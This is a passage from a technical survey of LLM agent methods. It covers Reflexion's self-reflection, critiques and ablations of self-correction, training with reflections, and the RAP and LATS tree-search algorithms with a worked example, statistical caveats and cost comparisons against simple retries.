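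Another experiment, on the 50 Rust problems, removed one component at a time. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and adding tests without written reflection left that figure unchanged. Reflection without tests lowered it to 52%, because the agent had no way to detect when a program was already correct and kept making harmful edits. The full method solved 68%. Each difference from the 60% baseline is only four problems, but the results suggest that tests and reflections help only when used together.

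The model also has to be good enough to use the feedback. StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, solved 26% of HumanEval both with and without Reflexion.

### Can a model correct itself without outside feedback?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, object that Reflexion's gains on reasoning tasks come from the oracle feedback. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the program used the correct answer to decide when to stop. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. These are GPT-4's scores, in percent:

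| Benchmark | First answer | Revised, with the correct answer as stopping signal | Revised twice, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| HotPotQA, without search | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The stopping signal keeps the model from revising a correct answer, so revision can't lower the score. Without the signal, the model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and GPT-3.5 did this on GSM8K more often than it corrected a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably judge whether their own reasoning is correct.

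When a question has only two possible answers, telling the model that its first answer is incorrect gives it the solution. In an example from the Reflexion paper's appendix, the question is whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The model first counts six for Craig and seven for Doherty, answers Doherty, and is told that this is incorrect. On the second attempt it counts seven for each but concludes that Craig has been in more, and is marked correct.

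The usual reply is that Reflexion was designed to rely on outside feedback. In ALFWorld the simulator determines whether the lamp is on, and in coding tasks a program either passes a test or fails it. Huang and colleagues accept this and recommend using such feedback where it is valid. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, also finds that self-correction works with reliable external feedback or after large-scale training in self-correction.

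The reply works well for ALFWorld but badly for HotPotQA, since someone who needs the answer to a question doesn't already have the answer key. Programming falls in between, because running the code gives real information but the model wrote the tests. In the Rust experiment without tests, reflection alone made the results worse, which supports Huang and colleagues.

### Reflecting or simply trying again

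Huang and colleagues also call for comparing methods that use the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, debate among several copies of a model reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. The corresponding test for Reflexion would compare it with an agent that gets the same number of attempts but has no memory of earlier ones.

Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *VRL-Bench* with three models, on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page tasks. Each agent had six attempts, and the two conditions shared the first attempt. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

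| Model | MiniWoB, plain retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, plain retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50 | 46 |

Reflexion did better in four of the six settings and worse in the other two, which were both benchmarks with GLM-4.7-FlashX. The 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano is unlikely to be due to chance, and it came on the benchmark where Reflexion had failed in 2023.

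Bai and colleagues then returned to ALFWorld and HotPotQA with GPT-4o mini. The agent wrote a reflection after every failure, but before each new attempt the program withheld the reflections with a set probability. On HotPotQA, the agent that always saw its reflections was slightly ahead of the agent without memory from the second to the fourth attempt, but finished at 49%, against 50%. The agent without memory had started at 36%, so plain retries recovered 14 questions, whereas in the 2023 experiment they had recovered none. On ALFWorld, the agent reached 76.1% when it always saw its reflections, 74.6% when it never saw them, and 81.3% when the program withheld them a quarter of the time.

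The two extremes also solved different tasks. On ALFWorld, the agent with reflections solved 15 tasks that the agent without them missed, and missed 13 that the other solved. A reflection bases the next attempt on one explanation of the failure. If that explanation is wrong, a fresh start is more likely to find another route. Tree search faces the same tradeoff between exploiting and exploring, which UCT handles with a formula, but standard Reflexion has no mechanism for it.

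In VEX², Bai and colleagues' own method, the model responds to each failure by listing several strategies for the whole task and dividing the remaining attempts among them. In one WebShop task, the agent had failed to buy the right foundation makeup. With five attempts left, the model assigned three to a different product, two to checking the options of the current one, and none to repeating the purchase. The next attempt succeeded. VEX² beat plain retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB and 8 to 17 points on WebShop, although the gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance.

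### Lessons that are false

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined old logs of Reflexion running on ALFWorld with GPT-3.5. Of the 50 tasks in which the agent wrote at least one reflection, 16 had what they call frozen memory, meaning that at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections in those 16 tasks mentioned the object the task was about. In one task the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, and all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The prompt contained the correct task description every time.

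Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks without any memory. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, where it had needed seven and eight attempts with its reflections. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts. False reflections had therefore slowed the agent on some tasks, but most of the 16 were also too hard for the model. GPT-4o mini's results support this, since it named the right object in every reflection and still solved only two tasks.

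Frozen memory was less common when feedback was more specific. Among tasks with reflections, it affected 82% in WebShop, where the agent learned only that it had failed, 32% in ALFWorld, and 17% in HumanEval, where a failed test shows which input went wrong. Dixit and colleagues then had a program search each failed ALFWorld trajectory for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating, and add those actions to the reflection prompt. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, but the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks.

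Current models show a similar pattern. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) had twelve GPT, Claude and Gemini models write programs that used a prescribed algorithm to solve optimization problems, such as where to open warehouses. Another model checked whether the code followed the algorithm and explained any violation. The next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases after such an explanation, compared with 25 of 64 when the feedback was only that the solution wasn't good enough.

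Across all types of failure, 66% of retries with reflection succeeded, compared with 39% of fresh starts. Reflection mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. Of 119 failed first attempts, one retry with reflection fixed 94 and one fresh start fixed 67, but after up to ten attempts the totals were 117 and 110. Much of the early gap came from Claude Sonnet 5, which kept labeling solutions optimal without proof until it received feedback about this. If those cases count as successes, the lead after one retry shrinks from 27 to 8. The agents that reflected also received their previous code, so the written advice may not explain the whole advantage. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 81 problems on the first attempt, so they had no retries to compare.

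*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), notes that a model may read a correct error message and still blame the wrong cause. Once the wrong diagnosis is in memory, it can affect every later attempt.

### Training models to reflect

Reflexion's lessons disappear when the program clears the memory. Some recent work uses reflections to produce training data, so their effect remains in the model's parameters.

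*RMSWeb* (2026) applies this to web agents. The agent retries each of more than 1,500 tasks it initially failed until it has succeeded twice or used up five rounds. With a written reflection between rounds, 33.6% of the tasks yielded two successful trajectories, compared with 20.9% without. The method deletes the reflections before training, so the model learns only from the successful actions.

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to recover from unreliable tools. They collected 24,510 real error messages from tools, sorted them into eight types, and inserted such errors into 557 simulated environments. An analyzer model compared failed and successful trajectories on the same tasks to extract rules for recovering from typical mistakes.

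To make one kind of training example, the program restores the environment to the moment just before the agent's first mistake, adds the matching rule to the prompt, and lets the agent continue. It keeps the continuation only if a check confirms that the task succeeded, then removes the rule from the stored prompt so that the model learns the corrected behavior without the written advice. Unlike Reflexion, this method requires returning to an intermediate state, but only in simulators during training. A second stage uses reinforcement learning with some faulty tools. The trained model averaged 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks and scored 29.1 on AgentNoiseBench, which tests agents under unreliable conditions. Both scores were higher than those of the earlier reflection methods that Dong and colleagues tested.

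## How does LATS combine tree search, tool calls and reflection?

LATS runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) over the steps of a ReAct agent. It carries out every action it considers, stores the real observation in the tree, and writes a reflection when a trajectory fails. Its closest forerunner is RAP (Reasoning via Planning), which also ran MCTS with a language model but had the model predict the results of its actions.

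### RAP: searching through predicted outcomes

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used one language model as both agent and world model. The agent proposes actions, and the world model predicts the next state from a description of the current state and a proposed action. The search relies entirely on these predictions and does not interact with a real environment.

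States and actions differ by task. In Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles, a state lists where every block is, and an action moves one block. In school maths problems, a state holds the quantities worked out so far, and an action is a smaller question, such as how old someone was four years ago, which the world model answers.

RAP gives each step a reward, which Hao and colleagues build from up to four ingredients, depending on the task:

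- the probability that the model assigns to the action
- the model's confidence in the predicted state, which is the share of sampled answers that agree with the most common one
- the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct
- a rule written for the task, such as how many of the goal's conditions the predicted blocks meet

RAP uses UCT for selection. At a leaf, the model proposes several actions and predicts the state each would lead to. Simulation then moves from one predicted state to the next, always taking the action with the highest reward, until the task ends or reaches a depth limit. Backpropagation updates the estimated value of each action on the path using the rewards of the steps that followed it. For maths problems, this value is the highest average reward among the continuations tried so far. After a fixed number of iterations, RAP usually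 returns the path with the highest reward.

*Chain-in-Tree* (2025) describes a shortcut in RAP's code. The program uses the world model to predict the next state only after the search has selected an action, so it makes no predictions for proposed actions that the search never selects.

RAP, using 20 iterations and LLaMA-33B, an open model much weaker than GPT-4, solved all the Blocksworld puzzles that needed two moves, 88% of those that needed four, and 42% of those that needed six. Chain of thought solved 17%, 2% and none with the same model, and 50%, 63% and 40% with GPT-4. In one puzzle, LLaMA first proposed putting the orange block on the red one immediately, which met one goal but blocked the other. Chain of thought followed that plan. RAP made the same mistake in its first iterations, then found another path.

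Some of this success came from knowledge that Hao and colleagues built into the program, which listed the legal moves at each state and compared the predicted blocks with the goal. In a test of different rewards, the success rate fell from 88% to 46% without the comparison, and to 14% when the model's own "Yes" was the only reward.

### Acting instead of predicting

A language model can often predict what happens when someone moves a block, because a few rules determine the result. But to predict the result of a Wikipedia search, the model would already need to know what the article says. If it makes up the article's contents, every later step in that branch relies on the made-up text.

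Zhou and colleagues therefore dropped the world model. When the agent in LATS proposes a search, the program runs the search and stores the text that comes back. They write a node as

s = [x, a₁…aᵢ, o₁…oᵢ]

where x is the task, the a's are the steps taken so far, and the o's are the observations. Following ReAct, the steps include thoughts as well as actions. For a task without tools, such as the Game of 24, LATS branches over chain-of-thought steps instead, and the nodes contain no observations from outside. Zhou and colleagues also combined the two for factual questions. That version first reasons without tools and turns to Wikipedia only if it fails.

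The change lets LATS score an action after its observation has arrived, whereas Tree of Thoughts scores a step from text the model wrote. A search that found nothing can therefore get a low score even if it sounded sensible beforehand. However, LATS has to run every candidate action before it can compare them, so it can't use RAP's shortcut of predicting results only for the selected ones. Zhou and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, because calling a tool such as a search engine usually takes fewer resources than having a language model predict the result. Running every candidate also requires the program to be able to return the environment to an earlier state.

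Unlike RAP, LATS has no world model, although the survey by Wei and colleagues lists both as searches over a "world-model tree".

### The six operations

Zhou and colleagues divide the algorithm into six operations, most of which they adapted from earlier methods.

| Operation | Input | Output | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The tree, with every node's value and visit count | One leaf to extend | MCTS, with the UCT rule |
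| Expansion | The text stored in that leaf, plus any reflections | n sampled actions with their observations, as new nodes | ReAct for the form of a step, Tree of Thoughts for sampling several |
| Evaluation | Each new node, including its observation | A value for the node | Tree of Thoughts for the scoring prompt, self-consistency for the vote |
| Simulation | The new node with the highest value | A finished trajectory and its reward | MCTS, with the guided steps of RAP |
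| Backpropagation | The reward and the path that led to it | Updated values along the path | MCTS |
| Reflection | A failed trajectory and its reward | A written note for later attempts | Reflexion |

LATS repeats the cycle until a trajectory succeeds or it has used its budget of k trajectories.

The simulation step differs most from the version used in Go. LATS repeats expansion and evaluation at every level instead of making random moves. It samples n actions, runs them, scores the results and continues from the best one, until the agent gives an answer or reaches the depth limit. With n = 5, a trajectory of seven steps can take 35 sampled actions, 35 tool calls and 35 evaluations.

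The pseudocode adds all these nodes to the tree, so a later iteration can branch from the middle of a failed trajectory, which Reflexion can't do.

LATS generates a reflection only when a trajectory fails or partly succeeds. On WebShop's shopping tasks, it prompts the model for a likely reason for the failure and a short new plan. The prompt includes an example in which the agent spent $100 on chips with a budget of $30. For programming, the model receives the failed tests and writes a few sentences explaining why the code is wrong.

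LATS stores the reflection with the failed trajectory and adds both to the agent's and evaluator's prompts in later iterations. The reflection can therefore improve steps anywhere in the tree, while the trajectory's score can lower the values only of nodes on the failed path. A mistaken reflection is also more harmful than a mistaken score, because it can mislead the agent or evaluator on branches unrelated to the failure.

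### How LATS scores a node

The value of a new node is a weighted average of two scores:

V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

The language model produces LM(s). Its evaluation prompt contains the trajectory so far and instructions to analyze the steps, concentrating on the latest thought, action and observation. The prompt for Wikipedia questions includes a note that an unfinished trajectory can still be correct. The model ends its analysis with a whole number from 1 to 10. Dividing by 10 puts this number on the same scale as a reward between 0 and 1.

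SC(s) is a self-consistency score. Zhou and colleagues reason that an action is more likely to be right if the model proposes it several times from the same node. The simplest measure is the share of the n samples that propose the action, so three out of five gives 0.6.

The model proposes actions before any tool runs, so of the two scores, only LM(s) can depend on the resulting observation. SC(s) also requires the program to recognize when two samples are the same action, which is easy for a short call such as `search[Solaris]` but harder for a paragraph of reasoning.

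The weight λ sets the balance. At λ = 1, only the model's judgment counts. Zhou and colleagues used n = 5 and an exploration weight of w = 1 unless they were testing other values, and chose the remaining settings by task:

| Task | λ | Trajectories (k) | Depth limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 0.5 | 50 | 7 |
| Game of 24 | 0.5 | 30 | 5 |
| WebShop | 0.8 | 30 | 15 |
| Programming | 0.8 | 8 | 8 |

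(For HotPotQA, they also give a depth limit of 6 in one place.)

### Correcting the backpropagation formula

Anyone who implements LATS from the main description will run into a problem with backpropagation. Zhou and colleagues number the nodes on a path from the root, s₀, to the last node, sₗ, and give these updates:

N(sᵢ) = N(sᵢ₋₁) + 1

V(sᵢ) = (V(sᵢ₋₁) · N(sᵢ₋₁) + r) / N(sᵢ)

Here r is the reward and i counts depth, so sᵢ₋₁ is the parent of sᵢ. Read literally, the formula computes a node's new value from its parent's value and gives every node one more visit than its parent. That can't be right, because the search reaches a node only through its parent, so the parent must have at least as many visits.

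The subscript should refer to time instead, with the node's own old value on the right-hand side. Zhou and colleagues give the correct rule in their introduction to MCTS, and their pseudocode uses it too:

V(s) ← (V(s) · (N(s) − 1) + r) / N(s)

This is a running average over visits. N(s) already includes the current visit, so the old value counts N(s) − 1 times and the new reward counts once. *ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on machine-learning tasks, gives the same rule in its description of MCTS.

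The starting visit count affects how fast a node's value changes. The pseudocode starts every counter at 1, so the evaluator's first score counts as one visit. It then adds one to a node's counter each time the search selects that node.

The pseudocode mistakenly increments only the selected children's visit counts, not the root's, so the root's count stays at 1. Because the logarithm of 1 is 0, the exploration bonus would be 0 for every first step, and the search would always choose the first step with the highest value. The example below avoids this by also adding one to the root's count after each trajectory.

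### One iteration, step by step

Suppose the question is "In which country was the director of the 2002 film *Solaris* born?" Answering it requires finding out who the director is and where that person was born. The settings are n = 5, w = 1 and λ = 0.5, and the numbers are made up for illustration.

The tree contains only the root, so selection returns the root. The model samples five first steps. Three are `search[Solaris]` (search A), one is `search[Solaris film]` (search B), and one is `lookup[director]`. The program merges the three copies of search A into one node and runs each distinct call.

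Search A returns a list of works called *Solaris*, which includes the 2002 film but without a director's name. The evaluator gives it 4 out of 10. Search B opens the article on the 1972 film and returns its director's name, Andrei Tarkovsky. The evaluator fails to account for the year and gives it 9. The lookup returns nothing because no page is open yet, and the evaluator gives it 3.

| First step | Samples | LM score | SC score | Value |
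|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50 |
| Search B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 |
| Lookup | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25 |

Search B narrowly has the highest value. If λ were below about 0.44, search A would have ranked first because of its three matching samples. At 0.8, the setting for WebShop and programming, search B would have scored 0.76 and search A 0.44.

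Simulation continues from search B. The model samples five more steps, the program runs and scores them, and the highest-scoring one looks up Tarkovsky's birthplace. The agent then answers "Russia", which the benchmark marks as wrong, so the reward is 0.

Backpropagation then updates the path. Search B started with one visit and now has a second, so its value becomes (0.55 × 1 + 0) / 2 = 0.275. The nodes below it on the path also lose half their value. Search A and the lookup keep their values because the trajectory didn't pass through them.

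The model also writes a reflection. For example, it might write that it read about the 1972 film when the question was about the 2002 one, and that it should check the year. LATS stores the reflection with the failed trajectory.

The second iteration begins at the root, which now has two visits.

| First step | Value | Visits | Bonus | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
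| Search B | 0.275 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Lookup | 0.25 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.08 |

The program selects Search A. Since a Wikipedia search changes nothing on Wikipedia, the program only has to restore the text stored in that node and add the reflection. With the reminder about the year, the model is more likely to open the article on the 2002 film, find that Steven Soderbergh directed it, and answer "United States". That answer receives a reward of 1, which ends the tree search.

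Search A kept its low score of 0.4 because the evaluator scores only new nodes. LATS still chose search A, despite the evaluator's mistake, because the failure lowered the value of search B. The reflection helped only after that choice.

### Why the first score matters so much

Since a correct answer ends the search, LATS never needs to average in a reward of 1. On a task like HotPotQA, where an answer is either right or wrong, every reward that affects a later choice is therefore 0. If a node starts with the value V₀ and m trajectories through it have failed, its value is

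V = V₀ / (m + 1)

For search B, this gives 0.55, then 0.275, then about 0.18. A node's own value can only fall here, unlike in Go, where the average combines wins and losses, so a move that looked weak at first can rise as wins come in. The search can still select a good step with a poor first score, either because of the exploration bonus or because failures have lowered the values of the alternatives.

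In the example, the lookup already ranks above search B after search B fails once, even though the evaluator gave the lookup the lowest score. If search A had failed too, LATS would have tried the lookup next, because its UCT score would have been about 1.30, against 1.02 for search B and 0.99 for search A. With w = 1, LATS tries all three first steps before it returns to any.

The averages are more informative when the reward allows for partial success. In WebShop, a purchase earns credit for each requirement it meets, so a trajectory that ends with the right product in the wrong size gives its path a higher value than one that ends with something else entirely.

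### When each node is a whole program

For programming problems, Zhou and colleagues made each action a complete program. The model first writes a few tests, as in Reflexion. LATS runs each program against them, and the observation lists the tests that passed and failed, along with any error messages. A child node is a new version of its parent's code, written with the parent's test results and the reflection in the prompt.

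Every node is already a complete program, so LATS skips simulation and uses the share of passed tests as the reward. A program that passes three of four tests earns 0.75. After at most eight iterations, each generating five programs, LATS submits the program with the highest value to the benchmark's hidden tests.

This is essentially Reflexion with branches, because LATS writes five versions at a time and can go back to an earlier one if the revisions make things worse. However, the reward is coarse. Four tests allow only five scores, so many programs will tie. As in Reflexion, the result also depends on how good the model's own tests are.

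Wei and colleagues describe this kind of search as looking for the best node instead of the best path. On HotPotQA, a node in the middle of the tree is an unfinished attempt, and its value is a prediction of how the attempt will end. In programming, the tests directly measure something about every node, so the search depends much less on the evaluator's judgment.

### A simplified version in public code

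Programs called LATS don't always follow the published algorithm. AG2's *Language Agent Tree Search*, a tutorial for an open-source agent toolkit, keeps the tree, the five candidates and the running average but changes much of the rest.

One model call handles both evaluation and reflection. It returns a written critique, a score from 0 to 10, and a statement of whether the task is solved. This version drops the self-consistency score. It also drops simulation, because the program passes each new node's score up the tree as soon as it creates the node. Visit counts start at 0, but that first score immediately raises them to 1, so the convention has the same effect as in the original. The search ends when the tree grows too deep or the model judges the task solved, even if no result from the environment confirms the answer.

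The tutorial's code also contains two errors that affect the search. When it computes the UCT score, it divides a node's value by its visit count, although the value is already an average, so good nodes lose their advantage too quickly. More seriously, it resets every score to 0 right after reading it from the model's reply, so all nodes have the same value and only the exploration bonus guides the search.

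## Which method did better on the same tasks, and at what cost?

When Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on the same tasks, LATS scored highest on all of them. It also used far more model calls than Reflexion. On short programming problems, other researchers later got better results by simply asking GPT-4 again whenever its program failed a test. The three methods differ as follows:

| | Tree of Thoughts | Reflexion | LATS |
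|---|---|---|---|
| What it searches | Reasoning steps | No individual steps; it repeats whole attempts | Reasoning steps and actions |
| Feedback | The model's judgment of partial work | The result of each finished attempt | Observations, the model's judgment of partial work, and the result of each finished attempt |
| Memory | The current tree | Up to three reflections | The tree, failed trajectories and reflections |
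| Search rule | Beam search or depth-first search | Restart from the beginning | Monte Carlo tree search with UCT |
| Tools | None | A few, such as Wikipedia search or running code | A few, such as Wikipedia search or running code |

### Scores on the same tasks

Zhou and colleagues ran most of their comparisons with GPT-3.5. For HotPotQA, they built versions of Tree of Thoughts and RAP that could search Wikipedia in the ReAct format. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

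| Method | HotPotQA, no tools | HotPotQA, with tools | HumanEval | MBPP | WebShop | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 34 | – | 46.9 | 54.9 | – | 8 |
| ReAct | – | 32 | 56.9 | 67.0 | 28 | – |
| Reflexion | – | 51 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 35 | 12 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 55 | 39 | 54.4 | 65.8 | – | 20 |
| RAP | 60 | 54 | 63.1 | 71.4 | – | 40 |
| LATS | 62 | 63 | 83.8 | 81.1 | 38 | 44 |
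| *Number of tasks* | 100 | 100 | 164 | 397 | 50 | 50 |
| *LATS trajectories or iterations per task* | 50 | 50 | 8 | 8 | 30 | 30 |

Access to Wikipedia lowered Tree of Thoughts' score from 55% to 39% and RAP's from 60% to 54%, while LATS stayed about the same. GPT-3.5 could already answer many of the questions without it, and an agent that relies on Wikipedia can fail because it doesn't find the right article. LATS scored highest, at 71%, when it first reasoned without tools and used Wikipedia only if that failed.

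On the programming tasks, Tree of Thoughts and RAP didn't see any test results, so the gap between their scores and LATS's reflects the missing feedback as well as the search method. Reflexion did see test results, so it is the closer comparison. The gap between LATS and Reflexion on HumanEval was much smaller with GPT-4. LATS solved 92.7% of the problems, Reflexion 91.0%, and GPT-4 alone 80.1%.

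LATS averaged 75.9 out of 100 on WebShop's partial-credit score, compared with 64.2 for Reflexion and 53.8 for ReAct. A model fine-tuned for web tasks averaged less than LATS, at 67.5, but met every requirement more often, in 45% of tasks. LATS was therefore better at finding products close to the request than at finding exactly the right one. Human experts averaged 82.1 and met every requirement in 59.6% of tasks.

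### What each part of LATS contributes

Zhou and colleagues removed or changed parts of LATS on HotPotQA with tools:

| Version | Questions solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Ten candidate steps per node | 65 |
| Standard LATS, with five candidates | 63 |
| Three candidates | 58 |
| Depth limit of 4 instead of 7 | 58 |
| No reflections | 58 |
| Exploration weight of 0.5 instead of 1 | 55 |
| One candidate | 48 |
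| Depth-first search instead of MCTS | 42 |
| No score from the language model | 37 |

The language model's score mattered most to LATS's results. Without it, LATS did no better on HotPotQA than 50 separate ReAct attempts, which solved 38% of the questions. The search was then guided only by the rewards for finished trajectories, which are all 0 until one succeeds.

Depth-first search still used the model's scores to prune weak branches, but it had no selection or backpropagation. The 21-point drop suggests that the model's scores alone are not enough, and that the search also needs a way to move on when a promising branch fails.

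With one candidate per step, the search has no alternatives to compare, so it works much like Reflexion, making one attempt at a time and writing reflections. As one would expect, its 48% is close to Reflexion's 51%. Using five candidates added 15 points but required sampling five times as many steps. More sampling can't explain the whole gain, since 250 separate ReAct attempts solved only 42%.

Removing the score, MCTS and the reflections one at a time lowered performance by 26, 21 and 5 points. These drops total 52 points, although LATS led a single ReAct attempt by only 31. The parts depend on one another, so removing one also makes the others less useful.

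Reflection adds only 5 points inside LATS, but Reflexion scored 19 points higher than plain ReAct. Part of that lead comes from having more attempts, and it shrinks to 13 points when ReAct gets 50 attempts.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that search and reflection help with many of the same questions. After a plain ReAct agent fails, its next attempt differs only by chance, so a reflection gives it a reason to try something else. LATS already tries something else because a failure lowers the values along the failed path, as in the *Solaris* example.

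### How much could be due to chance

Many of these comparisons rest on few tasks. The standard error of a difference indicates how much it would typically vary if the researchers drew new tasks at random. For LATS and RAP on HotPotQA with tools, it is

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 100 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 100) ≈ 0.069

The observed difference of 0.09 is about 1.3 standard errors. By convention, a difference needs to be about two standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The same calculation for the other main comparisons gives:

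| Comparison | Lead of LATS (points) | Lead in tasks | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, against RAP | 9 | 9 | 1.3 |
| HotPotQA, against Reflexion | 12 | 12 | 1.7 |
| HumanEval with GPT-3.5, against Reflexion | 15.7 | about 26 | 3.4 |
| HumanEval with GPT-4, against Reflexion | 1.7 | about 3 | 0.6 |
| MBPP, against Reflexion | 11.1 | about 44 | 3.7 |
| WebShop success, against Reflexion | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
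| Game of 24, against RAP | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |

The calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. If both methods answered the same questions, comparing them question by question could be more decisive. If LATS solved every question RAP solved plus nine more, its lead would be unlikely to be luck. If LATS alone solved 20 questions and RAP alone solved 11, the lead would still be nine, but it could easily be luck.

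Reflexion's 35% success rate on WebShop doesn't fit the stated sample of 50 tasks, because 35% of 50 is 17.5. The figure must come from a different number of tasks or an average of several runs.

Only the GPT-3.5 programming results in the table are unlikely to be due to chance. But they don't show that tree search caused the improvement. LATS could write up to 40 programs per problem, and Zhou and colleagues didn't compare it with an agent that writes 40 separate programs and submits the one that passes the most tests.

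On HotPotQA, the search received oracle feedback and stopped as soon as it found the correct answer. The 63% is therefore the share of questions for which at least one of up to 50 trajectories reached the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues chose this setup because earlier work had used it and it tests how well each method uses good feedback. But it makes the single ReAct attempt, which scored 32%, a poor baseline.

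Even the stronger baseline, 50 ReAct attempts, may be weak. It gained only 6 points over a single attempt, whereas Bai and colleagues' GPT-4o mini agent without memory gained 14 points from five retries on the same benchmark.

Some results also differ between tables in the paper. The main results table gives Tree of Thoughts with tools 39%, but both cost tables give it 49% with the same settings. One of the cost tables lists 39% for 30 trajectories and 49% for 50, so the main table may contain the result for the smaller budget. If 49% is the right figure, LATS leads Tree of Thoughts by 14 points instead of 24, and LATS with depth-first search, at 42%, does worse than Tree of Thoughts instead of slightly better. LATS itself scores 63% in most tables and 61% in one.

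### Tokens and model calls

Zhou and colleagues measured how many tokens and nodes each tree search used on the HotPotQA questions it solved, with a limit of 50 trajectories:

| Method | Tokens per solved question | Nodes per solved question |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | 210,215 | 84.05 |
| RAP | 176,500 | 70.60 |
| LATS | 173,290 | 66.65 |

LATS used 18% fewer tokens on average than Tree of Thoughts but only 2% fewer than RAP. These averages leave out failed searches, which run until the budget is used up. Zhou and colleagues expect the advantage of LATS to grow when failures are included, because it fails less often. The averages also cover different questions, because each method solved a different set.

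*MASTER* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that LATS with GPT-4 used an average of 185,392 tokens per question on 100 HotPotQA questions, including failures. At the April 2024 prices for GPT-4 Turbo, $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, each question would cost between $1.85 and $5.56.

Their own method used 10,937 tokens, about 6% as many. It also builds a tree, but it skips the simulation phase, generates two candidates per step and allows about three expansions. It stops when the model judges an answer correct, so it doesn't need the answer key. It solved 76.0% of the questions with two candidates per step and 73.3% with one. On WebShop and MBPP, using one candidate instead of two lowered the score by less than a point.

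The accuracy comparison with LATS is less clear. Gan and colleagues ran LATS with GPT-4 and reported the better of their result and the published one. Their LATS scores (71.0% on HotPotQA, 38.0% on WebShop and 81.1% on MBPP) are identical to those Zhou and colleagues published for GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 runs therefore did no better, which suggests that the new setup differed in some way that hurt LATS.

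*The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested several agents on HotPotQA, WebShop, HumanEval and a set of maths problems, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. LATS averaged 71 model calls per task, the most of any agent tested, while chain of thought made one. The original LATS code made these calls one after another, so Kim and colleagues rewrote it to run them in parallel.

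UCT counts how often the search has visited a node but not how many resources those visits used, so it doesn't penalize a branch whose steps are long and use more resources. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier search methods in general, including Tree of Thoughts and LATS.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LATS requires more computation than ReAct or Reflexion. They recommend it for difficult tasks such as programming, or when performance matters more than efficiency.

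### Comparing LATS with simple retries

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested that recommendation on HumanEval. They ran LATS and Reflexion alongside three much simpler approaches:

- Retry asks the same model again, up to five times in total, if its program fails the example tests that come with the problem. It uses a temperature of 0, at which GPT-4's answers can still vary slightly.
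- Warming does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5, so later programs differ more.
- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

They repeated the main experiment five times with models from early 2024, then checked the results with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Costs are for all 164 problems.

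| Approach | Solved, 2024 models (%) | Cost | Solved, 2023 models (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one answer | 73.9 | $0.05 | 75.2 | $0.04 |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 80.4 | $9.49 | 77.4 | $8.97 |
| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6 | $1.93 | 86.5 | $2.94 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8 | $3.90 | 80.2 | $8.29 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0 | $134.50 | 83.5 | $360.02 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0 | $2.51 | 88.8 | $3.95 |
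| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2 | $2.45 | 90.6 | $3.88 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | $0.27 | 87.6 | $0.42 |

With GPT-4, both LATS and Reflexion did slightly worse than a single answer from the same model. Warming did better than both, and its worst run (92.1%) beat LATS's best run (91.5%). LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming with the 2024 models and 93 times as much with the older ones.

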